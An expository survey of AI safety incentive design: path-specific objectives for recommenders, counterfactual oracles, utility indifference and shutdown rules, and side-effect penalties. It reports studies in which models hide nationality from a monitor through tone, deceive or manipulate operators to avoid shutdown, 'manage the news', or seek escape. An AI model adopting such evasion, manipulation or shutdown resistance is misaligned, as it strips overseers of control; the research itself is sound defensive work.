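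Carey credits Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the reward it can expect from each action in each state. If the modeller draws the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, its action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the test flags the next state. If the modeller draws the agent as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, the utility is the estimate itself. The next state is then a side effect, and the test does not flag it. Both diagrams describe the same software, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective in either case. Carey's test for impact incentives flags the next state in both diagrams, but it doesn't distinguish tuned effects from accidental ones.

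Kenton and colleagues reply with the actor-critic system from the previous section. They agree that a plausible diagram with the critic as the only agent gives the wrong answer, because the test finds no incentive on the state or the reward. But their procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, and the mechanisms show how the two are connected. If actions began to affect the state differently, the critic would change its scores, and the actor would change its choices in response. The actor would not respond if the critic's scoring rule stayed fixed.

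On this view, the error was to apply a single-agent test to a system with two agents. Kenton and colleagues say that a suitable multi-agent concept should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, but they don't define one. They also note that leaving the critic out of the diagram gives a single-agent model in which the test does flag the state and the reward. However, the test can't be used to decide which level of detail a model needs.

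Causal games provide a language for defining the missing concept. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023) suggests, as future work, asking whether a given agent has an incentive on a variable in any outcome where all the agents behave rationally. Asking this about one agent at a time may not be enough. Carey observes that adding the predictor to the Q-learning diagram as a second agent, with its own utility for accuracy, does not change which variables the existing test flags. Christiano's objection therefore seems correct for the single-agent test, and the reply explains why the test fails but does not yet provide a replacement.

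Carey left the full analysis of several agents to future work in 2024, but expects a test for that case to differ from the current one. It could rule out more incentives, because a rational opponent behaves in fewer ways than an arbitrary environment. It could also find new ones, because an opponent who anticipates an agent's policy can respond to it even if no arrow connects the agent's decision to the result. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which one agent's choice affects a second agent's utility but has no path to the first agent's utility, which depends on what the second agent does. The first agent can still benefit from its policy through the second agent's response, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not recognise the first agent's choice as a decision.

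### What designers know about the arrows

Designers know many of the arrows in some parts of a recommender because they built the system. For example, they know how clicks become reward and which inputs the recommender receives.

A test rules out an incentive based on which arrows are missing from the diagram. An unnecessary arrow can cause a false alarm, but omitting a real one can make a dangerous system look safe. To rule out an incentive, designers therefore need to know that certain effects are exactly zero, which is usually harder than showing that an effect exists.

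For learned components, the code often can't show this. The click predictor's code may be the same whether or not its training data include the effects of earlier posts. The company controls the data, so it can check, but it has to look beyond the list of inputs. Inputs can also carry unintended information. Everitt and colleagues warn that a program without direct access to a sensitive attribute may still learn about it through unexpected correlations with what it observes.

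The argument is weakest for human users, because nobody designed their reactions. Trials can show that posts change opinions on average, but finding no average change doesn't justify removing the arrow. In the flip model above, switching from calm to heated posts reverses every user's opinion while leaving the average the same. The arrows may also change over time, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to represent in causal diagrams.

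A cautious designer could draw every arrow that might exist, but the test would then flag opinion in almost any recommender rewarded for clicks, so the designer would learn little from it. The test is more informative when the training method guarantees that an arrow is missing, as MONA does by leaving later rewards out of the objective for each action.

Carey also says that designers with plentiful experimental data might be able to calculate some safety and fairness properties directly, without the diagram. The graphical tests are therefore most useful when designers are sure which effects are absent but don't know the size of the rest.

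## Removing an incentive by rewarding a counterfactual outcome

The designers of a recommender can't stop posts from changing opinions, but they can choose what to reward. One design rewards the clicks a recommender would have received if users had kept their original opinions. Carey and colleagues first proposed it in 2020, and Kenton and colleagues later criticised it.

Koen Holtman, who has proposed similar agent designs, gives an example where this works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user leaves the first time they decline to click. Users click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but anyone who does starts to like pandas and clicks on all the rest. Five cat posts therefore get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the reward is instead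 calculated as if nobody's opinion of pandas changed, the panda posts count for only 0.66 clicks on average, and the recommender shows cats.

The difficulty is training a click predictor that leaves out the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the predictor estimate how many clicks each post would get if the site offered that post alone. Holtman replies that learning from one post per user would leave much less training data and might make recommendations much worse.

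### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to any part of the environment that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

A reward for the delicate state can be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank the state's possible values, as with political beliefs, or designers may not trust themselves to write such a ranking. If the delicate state is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that tampers with it may also disable the penalty for tampering. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, since rewarding an agent for moving the price of an asset could amount to market manipulation. Designers may also want to divide responsibilities, just as judges apply the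 law without regard to the political consequences.

The rest of the environment is "robust" state, which the agent may influence. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but users' loyalty to a site as robust, because they see nothing wrong with a site winning loyalty through good recommendations.

### The path-specific objective

The designer chooses a default action ā and marks some variables Z as delicate. Scoring a candidate action a takes two runs of the causal model.

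1. Run the model with the default action and record the values Z_ā that the delicate variables take.
2. Run it again with action a and the same noise. Wherever an equation uses a delicate variable, supply the recorded value.
3. Add up the utility from the second run.

The agent maximises the average result over the noise,

E[U with A set to a and Z set to Z_ā].

The path-specific effect is this quantity minus the expected utility of the default action. The amount subtracted is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is best. If the agent will act again later, the calculation also assumes a fixed policy for those later actions.

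The test for an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, but here it is the objective.

In the recommender table from earlier, suppose opinion is delicate and a calm post is the default. Calm posts leave opinions unchanged, so each post's score is the number of clicks it would get from users with unchanged opinions. For a heated post, that number is the table's unobserved entry.

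| Unobserved entry | Score of a calm post | Score of a heated post | Post chosen | Opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Calm | Unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Heated | Changed |

If the entry is 0.3, the new objective works as intended. The recommender switches to calm posts, which get 0.3 fewer clicks than the 0.7 that heated posts actually earn. If the entry is 0.6, the recommender keeps showing heated posts and opinions change as before. The path-specific objective removes the incentive on opinion in both cases, but it changes what users see only when the entry is below 0.4.

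The result also depends on the default. If the default is a heated post, the recorded opinion is the changed one, so a heated post scores 0.7 and a calm post scores 0.5 (the earlier figure for a calm post shown to a user whose opinion had changed). The recommender then shows heated posts whatever the unobserved entry is. A company that used its existing feed of heated posts as the default would therefore keep showing heated posts.

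### Why no incentive remains

In the proof, supplying recorded values for the delicate variables has the same effect as deleting every arrow into them from the agent's actions and from the robust state that those actions affect. No directed path then leads from the agent's actions to any delicate variable, so by the graphical test, no model with that diagram can have an instrumental control incentive on those variables. Farquhar and colleagues complete the proof by showing that an agent with the path-specific objective behaves like one that maximises ordinary utility in this edited model.

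The incentive is therefore absent in the edited model, but the agent acts in a world where the causal effects represented by the deleted arrows still exist. The proof also doesn't require the recorded values to be accurate, only that they don't depend on the agent's action. If a designer assumed that every user was a committed pacifist, the recommender would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions, but it would choose posts to suit pacifists, whatever its actual users believed.

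Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to find more sensible values for the delicate state. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the state usually develops, or assume that it stays as it is. The last option includes the original proposal to predict clicks from a frozen model of users' preferences. Several earlier proposals to stop agents from tampering with their rewards also fit the framework, and *Human Control* (2023) describes a rule for shutting down agents as another special case.

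### The barging and recommendation experiments

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent barges the person into a river and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and assumes it will not change. On that assumption, barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route.

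In another version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short route, because the person's current position is the river. Its average reward is 1.43. If barging carried a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent would score −1, the path-specific agent 1, and its accident-prone version 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that the agent responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. But the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid such accidents.

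The second experiment uses a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click return more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Training lasts 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. By default, this process favours networks that attract predictable users and make those users' tastes even more predictable.

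Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which networks to copy. In that score, they replaced users' current preferences with their starting preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, or preferences given by a rule under which each user's favourite topic slowly gains appeal. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the version based on random recommendations reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

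Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because these simulated users always come to like what they see. Accurate recommenders cause more drift because they show each user the same topics repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, moving the networks to new groups of users at every step. In this experiment it slowed the drift at first, but it also made the networks more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted further.

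### Side effects and stability

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people manage to think for themselves even though many others try to influence them.

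But the posts that most interest a user might also be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would then do it anyway, as in the 0.6 row of the table. One bad example can show that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable is an open problem. Any manipulable state is vulnerable to some behaviour, so the designer has to show that the agent won't behave that way by accident while pursuing something else.

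Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing users' preferences. An agent with such a penalty tries not to influence people, so it might discourage them from developing new interests. An agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them in either direction. But the objective doesn't help with echo chambers or filter bubbles, which can form without anyone intending them. Adding an impact penalty might help with these but would bring back some of the bad incentives.

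*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that counts side effects, as Carey's impact incentive does. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. By this definition, an agent can have an incentive to influence preferences even if its objective uses only the preferences people would have had without its influence.

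Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without its influence will encourage him to write. Derek then becomes a poet and finds he hates it. The assistant gains nothing from this change in his preferences, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them, but its best policy still changes them.

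Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective that forbids the AI from altering the natural development of preferences at all. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing. The method of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this problem because it permits side effects. Their narrower definition is still useful for finding out why an agent influences people, but a user worried about being radicalised has more reason to care about the broader one.

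### When two variables carry the same information

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, AI safety researchers, raised a different objection to the counterfactual reward for clicks. They describe a mobile game in which an algorithm chooses an opponent for each new player, with the aim of getting the player to buy expensive items. If a stronger opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the loser may overrate that weapon and buy one. To prevent this, the designers reward the algorithm for the purchases that players would make if their ranking of the items had not changed.

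Suppose first that players choose between a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive one that is no better. They learn the same thing about fighting from either opponent, so the choice of opponent affects only how they rank the items. With the original ranking, a player would buy the cheaper sword after either match. The design works in this case because the algorithm gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

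In a variant of this example, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword and is also no better than the plain sword. Players who lose to a mace come to prefer maces, but they also learn how to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Skill learned | Purchase | Does this happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sword | Equally good | Sword | Sword | Yes |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | Mace | Yes |
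| Mace | Equally good | Mace | Unknown | Never |

The counterfactual reward for choosing the opponent with the mace depends on the last row. If players buy the weapon they rank highest and break ties by choosing the cheaper one, they would buy the sword. If they buy the weapon they know how to use, they would buy the mace. Both models fit every match in the algorithm's data. Under the second model, the algorithm predicts that even players with the original ranking would buy a mace, so it continues to choose mace-wielding opponents, as it did before the designers changed its reward.

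Large datasets may contain a few players who fit the last row, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these players could be very unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist's behaviour.

The researchers who made the original proposal agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to control it, especially when the variable is statistically related to the agent's utility. They adopted the name "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish deliberate control from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem is worse than this suggests, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

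Holtman replied by redrawing the diagram with an added arrow from gameplay knowledge to item ranking. He also kept a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, since an opponent who steals all of a player's possessions will make them buy replacements. The designers can then reward the algorithm for what players would buy if neither gameplay knowledge nor item ranking had changed. They can do the same with other variables, but each addition makes the algorithm worse at raising sales. Holtman remarks that it would eventually be simpler to choose opponents at random. He prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive, because other routes to the same result may remain.

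The counterexample does not contradict the theorem, because the algorithm still has no instrumental control incentive on item rankings. If rankings really determine purchases, the algorithm has learned the wrong model, and an experiment could correct it, perhaps by teaching some players to use a mace without letting them see a mace win. If skills determine purchases, the designers have protected the wrong variable. Armstrong has proposed defining the counterfactual in terms of a random future event, which shares no information with anything the agent can affect now.

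### Why experiments cannot measure most of these effects

Even with the correct diagram, experiments usually can't determine the path-specific objective. Suppose a heated post makes a user visit the site more often. The extra visits lead to more clicks, which should count towards the reward because loyalty is robust. But they also expose the user to more posts, which change the user's opinions, and this effect should not count. We therefore need to know how often the user would visit after the heated post to work out the clicks, and how often the same user would visit after the default post to work out the opinions, but we can't observe both for any one user.

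Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a variable like this a "recanting witness"; confidence in the job-search trial was another. Steen and Vansteelandt report Avin and colleagues' theorem that, if the noise terms are independent and the graph has no hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identified exactly when there is no recanting witness. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness because it affects both later rewards and later delicate state. They conclude that these path-specific effects are not identifiable from experiments unless they span only a single time step.

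Even for single steps, researchers need the assumption from the job-search trial that certain variables are independent across hypothetical worlds. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists it among the usual assumptions. For the recommender, it requires that the opinion a user would hold after a calm post be unrelated to how that user would respond to a heated post while holding any given opinion.

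The earlier example of bold and cautious users violates this assumption, because their unrecorded temperament affects both. If the default is a calm post, a heated post scores 1 click in the no-effect model and 0 in the flip model, while a calm post scores 0 in both. The recommender would therefore show heated posts in the first model, but in the second it could show either kind and score the same. No experiment on posts, opinions and clicks can distinguish the two models.

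A designer with a simulator can compute the objective exactly. For real users, Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximations and note that milder assumptions sometimes give bounds. A poor approximation still removes the incentive as long as the recorded values don't depend on the agent's action, but it may make the agent choose badly.

### Later tests

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied the method to two small games. In the first, a player who is strong with probability 0.9 chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent attacks anyone who retreats. The player earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. An ordinary agent always defends, bluffing when it is weak, and earns 2.9 on average. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the arrow from the player's move to the opponent's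 decision during training. With nothing to gain from bluffing, the agent learned to play honestly, which earns 2.8 on average.

In the second game, the agent sees a hidden number and sends a report to a partner, who bets on the number. The agent usually benefits when the partner bets correctly, but 10% of the time it would gain more from a wrong bet. It can gain reward only by influencing its partner, so when that influence no longer counted, all policies were equally good and the agent learned nothing. A different method, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects those that fail, found the best honest policy in both games. Both games are simple enough to solve by hand, but the second shows that removing an agent's incentive to deceive someone can also remove its incentive to inform them.

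*MONA* describes the counterfactual reward for clicks as a special case of its method, and tests the method on language models. In one experiment, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

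With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. A model trained with MONA received the same feedback, but the reward for the final decision did not influence how it learned to write summaries. It achieved about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

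MONA avoids the recanting witness problem because it leaves later rewards out of the objective for each step. But the source of the overseer's approval matters. In another version, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the resulting loan decision. The hidden hints about nationality returned because the approval again depended on what the summary led a later decision-maker to do.

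## Hypothetical events in shutdown, oracle and side-effect rules

A path-specific objective scores an agent as if its actions had no effect on some part of the world. Other safety rules score it as if a particular event had occurred, such as nobody pressing the shutdown button, nobody reading the answer, or the agent doing nothing. These events are easier to describe than an opinion unaffected by the agent, and designers can sometimes make them happen. How well the rules work depends largely on whether the agent's choices are related to the event.

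### Compensating an agent for shutdown

An agent that maximises almost any utility function has a reason to stay switched on, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The threat may not be enough, because it gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

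*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a version of this idea in a three-step model. The agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action a₂. The programmers supply a utility function U_N for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards a proper shutdown.

An agent that applies U_S if somebody presses the button and U_N otherwise has an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. If normal work is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 2, the agent will give up some utility to keep the programmers away from the button, for example by deceiving them. If a shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent gains when they press the button, so it might do something alarming to make them press it.

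Utility indifference adds a compensating term to U_S:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

If a shutdown is worth 2, the compensation is 8, and if it is worth 20, the compensation is −10. In both cases, the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the compensation doesn't depend on a₂ and so doesn't affect which second action is best. They also prove that the agent won't sacrifice anything, however small, just to change the probability of a press. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain nobody will press it.

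An agent with that certainty has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose making the machinery stop on command lowers utility by 0.1, and machinery that keeps running after a shutdown lowers U_S by 1,000.

| Software | Value if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Compensation | Total if pressed |
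| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops on command | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Keeps running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The compensation covers the damage in full, so the agent saves the 0.1 and writes software that ignores shutdown commands.

The agent may also want the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10, and the compensation raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it expects 10 with the arm and only 5 without it.

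Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". It does no damage in the coin example, but an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to destructive action whenever it got bad news, so that the programmers would press the button. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, the agent would have a reason to change that tendency.

The problem comes from the difference between observing and intervening. Once the arm exists, an unpressed button is evidence that the coin landed heads. Intervening to keep the button unpressed would give no evidence about the coin, so building the arm and watching the coin would each be worth 5. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem but thought the construction example would be harder to fix.

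### What human control requires beyond indifference

Jessica Taylor described a causal version of indifference in 2016, which Carey and Everitt analyse in *Human Control*. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)],

where "do" marks an intervention. This is a path-specific objective that leaves out the path from the agent's first action to the button. Because the agent has to plan for both cases, it no longer neglects the machinery. Software that keeps running scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, while software that stops on command scores 9.9.

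Both versions remove the agent's instrumental control incentive on the shutdown request, but Carey and Everitt give an example in which both still lead to manipulation. An operator wants the system off half the time and, unless manipulated, asks for a shutdown whenever they want one. The system manipulates the operator because doing so gains it some reward whatever they request. As a side effect, the operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, which leaves them with a utility of −4. Their average utility is −0.25, which is lower than if the system had shut down.

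Carey and Everitt therefore define control by how the agent and the human behave together, rather than by the agent's incentives. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests a shutdown, let S = 0 mean that the agent and any subagents have shut down, and let U be the human's utility. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so a request always leads to a shutdown.
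- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would be better off with the system off.
- Caution: E[U with S set to 0] ≥ 0, so a shutdown would leave the human, on average, no worse off than some neutral level.

The definition of obedience involves an intervention because otherwise an agent that kept people from ever asking it to shut down would count as obedient. The caution requirement rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that nobody could sensibly switch it off.

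Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility is never negative under such a policy. When the human expects a shutdown to be better, they ask for one and get it. Otherwise, they expect to do at least as well by leaving the system on. Their expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the system always shut down, and always shutting down gives an expected utility of zero or more by the caution condition.

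The conditions don't forbid all manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The agent can still meet the conditions because people are better off leaving it on.

The larger difficulty is that vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three conditions, but they acknowledge that a designer who knew the human's utility function could simply have the agent maximise it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) raises a similar objection. Obedience is easier to check, since a tester can issue requests at random and observe the agent's response. But someone still has to define shutdown, which isn't simple for a system that runs an electricity network.

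Researchers have continued to work on indifference and question its aims. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman simulated a related design in toy universes and proved that it accepts correction in a broader class of them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that places no value on its own preservation can be converted into one that accepts updates.

Others doubt that an agent should be neutral about shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that want people to switch them off, and argues that their incentive to manipulate people into doing so is not a serious problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents avoid causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to request shutdown.

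Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If a trusted oracle forecasts high profits for a company, investors may respond in a way that makes the forecast come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore gain by choosing answers that bring about predictable outcomes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worse case, in which the oracle wants to escape and some answer would persuade people to release it.

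Their counterfactual oracle works as follows.

1. Someone asks for a forecast of a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With some small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

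If the reward for accuracy is −(F − o)², the oracle's best answer o is the average of F given an erasure, E[F | E]. This average doesn't depend on o, because nobody sees o when an erasure occurs. The oracle therefore gains nothing from manipulative answers, as long as it can't manipulate the automated system. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the diagram for this design has two copies of the world, and people read the answer in only one of them. The oracle's reward depends on the other copy, so no path runs from its answer through the actual world to its reward.

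Erasures do occur, unlike the combination of skill and ranking in the mobile game. If a random device decides when they occur, the erased questions are a representative sample of all the questions, and observing an erasure gives the same information as causing one. The oracle can then learn E[F | E] from experience, so nobody has to model a world that never existed.

This works only if the oracle cannot influence the device. Otherwise, the oracle could steer erasures towards questions it found easy, managing the news like the agent with the mechanical arm.

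The oracle gets little feedback because it learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, users have to ask about 100 questions for each answer it learns from. Raising the rate gives more feedback but leaves users with fewer answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes that erasures occur only in the system's planning model. Users then lose no answers, but the forecasts depend on what the model predicts would happen without them.

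Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on forecasts of the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A small neural network trained only on cases where the forecast was erased before anyone read it learned to predict those profits almost perfectly. But its forecasts remained wrong when people read them, because reading a forecast that would otherwise have been correct raised the company's profit by 30%.

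The design also limits what people can ask, because the automated system must be able to score the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. Users also cannot ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. If the first oracle predicted that they would, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

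Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes the wrong world, because the assumption that nobody reads it becomes false as soon as somebody does. How much this matters depends on the question. For a warning, people usually want to know what will happen if nobody acts on it, but a company planning its budget would rather know its actual profit.

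One could instead ask for a forecast that remains correct after people read it. In the experiment, the only such forecast for the company that would have made 6 is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In general, there may be several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would prove correct, because the first answer would discourage investors and the second would encourage them. The oracle's choice between them would therefore affect whether the startup succeeds.

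Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range chosen by a fixed rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the forecast for the case where nobody reads it to the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach by repeatedly updating it. For the company, the range would be 6 to 10.5. This removes the oracle's discretion but gives a less precise answer.

More recent proposals often ask a predictor to suppose that nobody reads its output, without ever actually erasing any output. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends such questions for "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It also warns that if the supposition contradicts the system's training data, any probability could seem valid. Actually erasing some outputs avoids this problem because the data then includes examples of the supposed event.

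Other researchers instead change how predictors are trained. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has predictors compete in a zero-sum game. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training that never uses the consequences of a prediction as feedback.

### Penalties for side effects

A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. A side-effect penalty is meant to prevent this without a list of everything the robot should leave alone. At each step, the agent receives

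task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state),

where β sets the size of the penalty.

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to get from the current state back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how much harder it has become, on average, to reach every possible state. If R(x; s) is close to 1 when the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 when it can't get there at all, relative reachability is the average over all states s of

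max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty is the total change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue each goal.

### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues show this with small gridworlds in which a conveyor belt moves one square per step. For simplicity, suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step at which an object is whole in either the current state or the baseline, but not both.

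Suppose first that the baseline is the starting state. A dish of sushi is travelling along the belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The sushi was whole at the start, so the agent loses a point for every step after the person eats it. To avoid this, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, although its task has nothing to do with the meal.

One remedy is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline can also lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break at step 5 of a 20-step episode, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. If the agent takes the vase off at step 1, the vase is still whole from step 5 onwards, while in the baseline it is broken. The agent loses 16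 points for this difference. It can avoid most of the penalty by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safely off the belt, it would stay intact if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there.

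However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the vase starts on the floor and the agent puts it on the belt. Immediately afterwards, the vase is still whole, as it would have been without that action. When it breaks a few steps later, skipping the latest action would not have saved it. The agent is therefore never penalized for breaking the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this with "inaction rollouts". After each action, they compare the future that follows the action with the one that follows skipping it, assuming in both that the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent puts it on the belt, so the agent receives a penalty for that action.

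| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a person | Vase the agent has rescued | Vase the agent puts on the belt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Agent takes it away | Stays safe | Agent pays when it breaks |
| Inaction from the start | Person eats it | Agent puts it back to break | Agent pays when it breaks |
| Stepwise inaction | Person eats it | Stays safe | Agent never pays |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Person eats it | Stays safe | Agent pays at once |

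### The original experiments

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in these worlds and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty.

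With inaction from the start as the baseline, most of the penalties tested made the agent put the vase back on the belt. The exceptions included a version of relative reachability that counts only whether the agent can reach a state, however long it takes. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version gave the agent no penalty to undo. The stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts worked well in both worlds.

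Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, including one with an off-switch. Only the version with stepwise inaction, rollouts and a penalty for changes in both directions passed all five. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same options.

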